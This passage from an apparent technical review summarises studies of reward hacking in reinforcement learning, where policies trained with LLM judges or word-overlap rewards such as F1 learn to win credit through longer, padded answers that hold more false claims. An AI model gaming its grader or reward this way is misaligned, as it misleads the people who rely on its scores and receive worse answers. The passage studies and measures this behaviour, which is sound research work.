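Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science prompts with one of two judges, the weaker GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three models from different developers served as a held-out panel: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

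| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The increase is more informative than the level, because newly credited criteria include many that the judge marks inconsistently. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly argues that a fixed bias in either judge only shifts its scores by a constant, so exploitation shows up as a gap between the judges' scores that grows during training.

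The difference also appeared on HealthBench, an outside benchmark. The medical policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept its gain. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weaker judge to about the same extent.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or only touched on the right topic. Averaging the two judges' scores would probably leave many of these errors in place.

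The panel isn't clearly more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of medical experts, the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9 on a balanced measure of agreement, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2. Some of the 15% to 28% may therefore be the panel's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker training judge, scored 76.3, only about 4 points lower, but the policy trained with it exploited it far more.

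A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves something out. To separate this problem from judging errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the starting model with the medical policy trained using the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the starting model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

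The rubrics help explain this, since 90.2% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded answers for including something and only 8.6% to criteria that checked whether statements were true or penalized unwanted content. The policy's answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims. A better judge can't fix this, because it would apply the same rubric. But the comparison without the rubric wasn't neutral, because the judges were instructed to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. No human raters compared the answers.

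### From pass or fail to graded overlap

A rule that checks math answers either accepts or rejects each one, while BLEU and ROUGE give partial credit. With graded scores, the answers in a group rarely all get the same reward, so GRPO almost always has a training signal, though the scores may favor worse answers.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, compared the two types of reward directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with the help of a search engine and rewarded either an exact match with the reference or word-overlap F1, which is computed like ROUGE-1. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks:

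| Reward | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 |

Training on F1 produced a lower F1 than training on exact match. Answers were about 18% longer, as expected when an extra word may earn partial credit. Later the policy often stopped answering. Xu and colleagues attribute this to no answer and a wrong answer both earning zero. But both also earn zero under exact match, and F1 gives many wrong answers partial credit, so the explanation is incomplete. Subtracting 0.1 for not searching and 0.1 for not answering prevented the collapse. Xu and colleagues didn't report results for training on exact match with the same penalties, so the last row doesn't show that F1 is the better reward.

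Other results conflict with theirs. *R1-Searcher* (2025) found that F1 produced better search agents than exact match. *ZeroSearch* (2025) switched from exact match to F1 because the policy wrote very long answers, which raised the chance of including the correct one. Such answers would fail a strict match, so the original check probably accepted any answer that contained the reference.

Partial credit also makes rewards hard to compare. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a reward that combined F1 with a bonus for correct format, which wrong answers also earned, reached the highest value in training (0.358) but the lowest peak exact-match rate (20.5%). With exact match alone, the reward peaked at 0.216 and the match rate at 21.6%.

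The two ways of combining a rule with a model work poorly when the rule is word overlap, because both rely on the rule accepting almost no wrong answers. In the Ohio story example, the false summary scored 0.96 on ROUGE-1 and the faithful one 0.25. If the rule accepts any score above 0.5, the false summary passes under Huang and colleagues' order without being checked by the model. The model could still accept the faithful one, but it could also accept universal sentences. With the same threshold, HERO's bands give the false summary at least 0.95 and the faithful one at most 0.05, so even a perfect reward model couldn't reverse their order.
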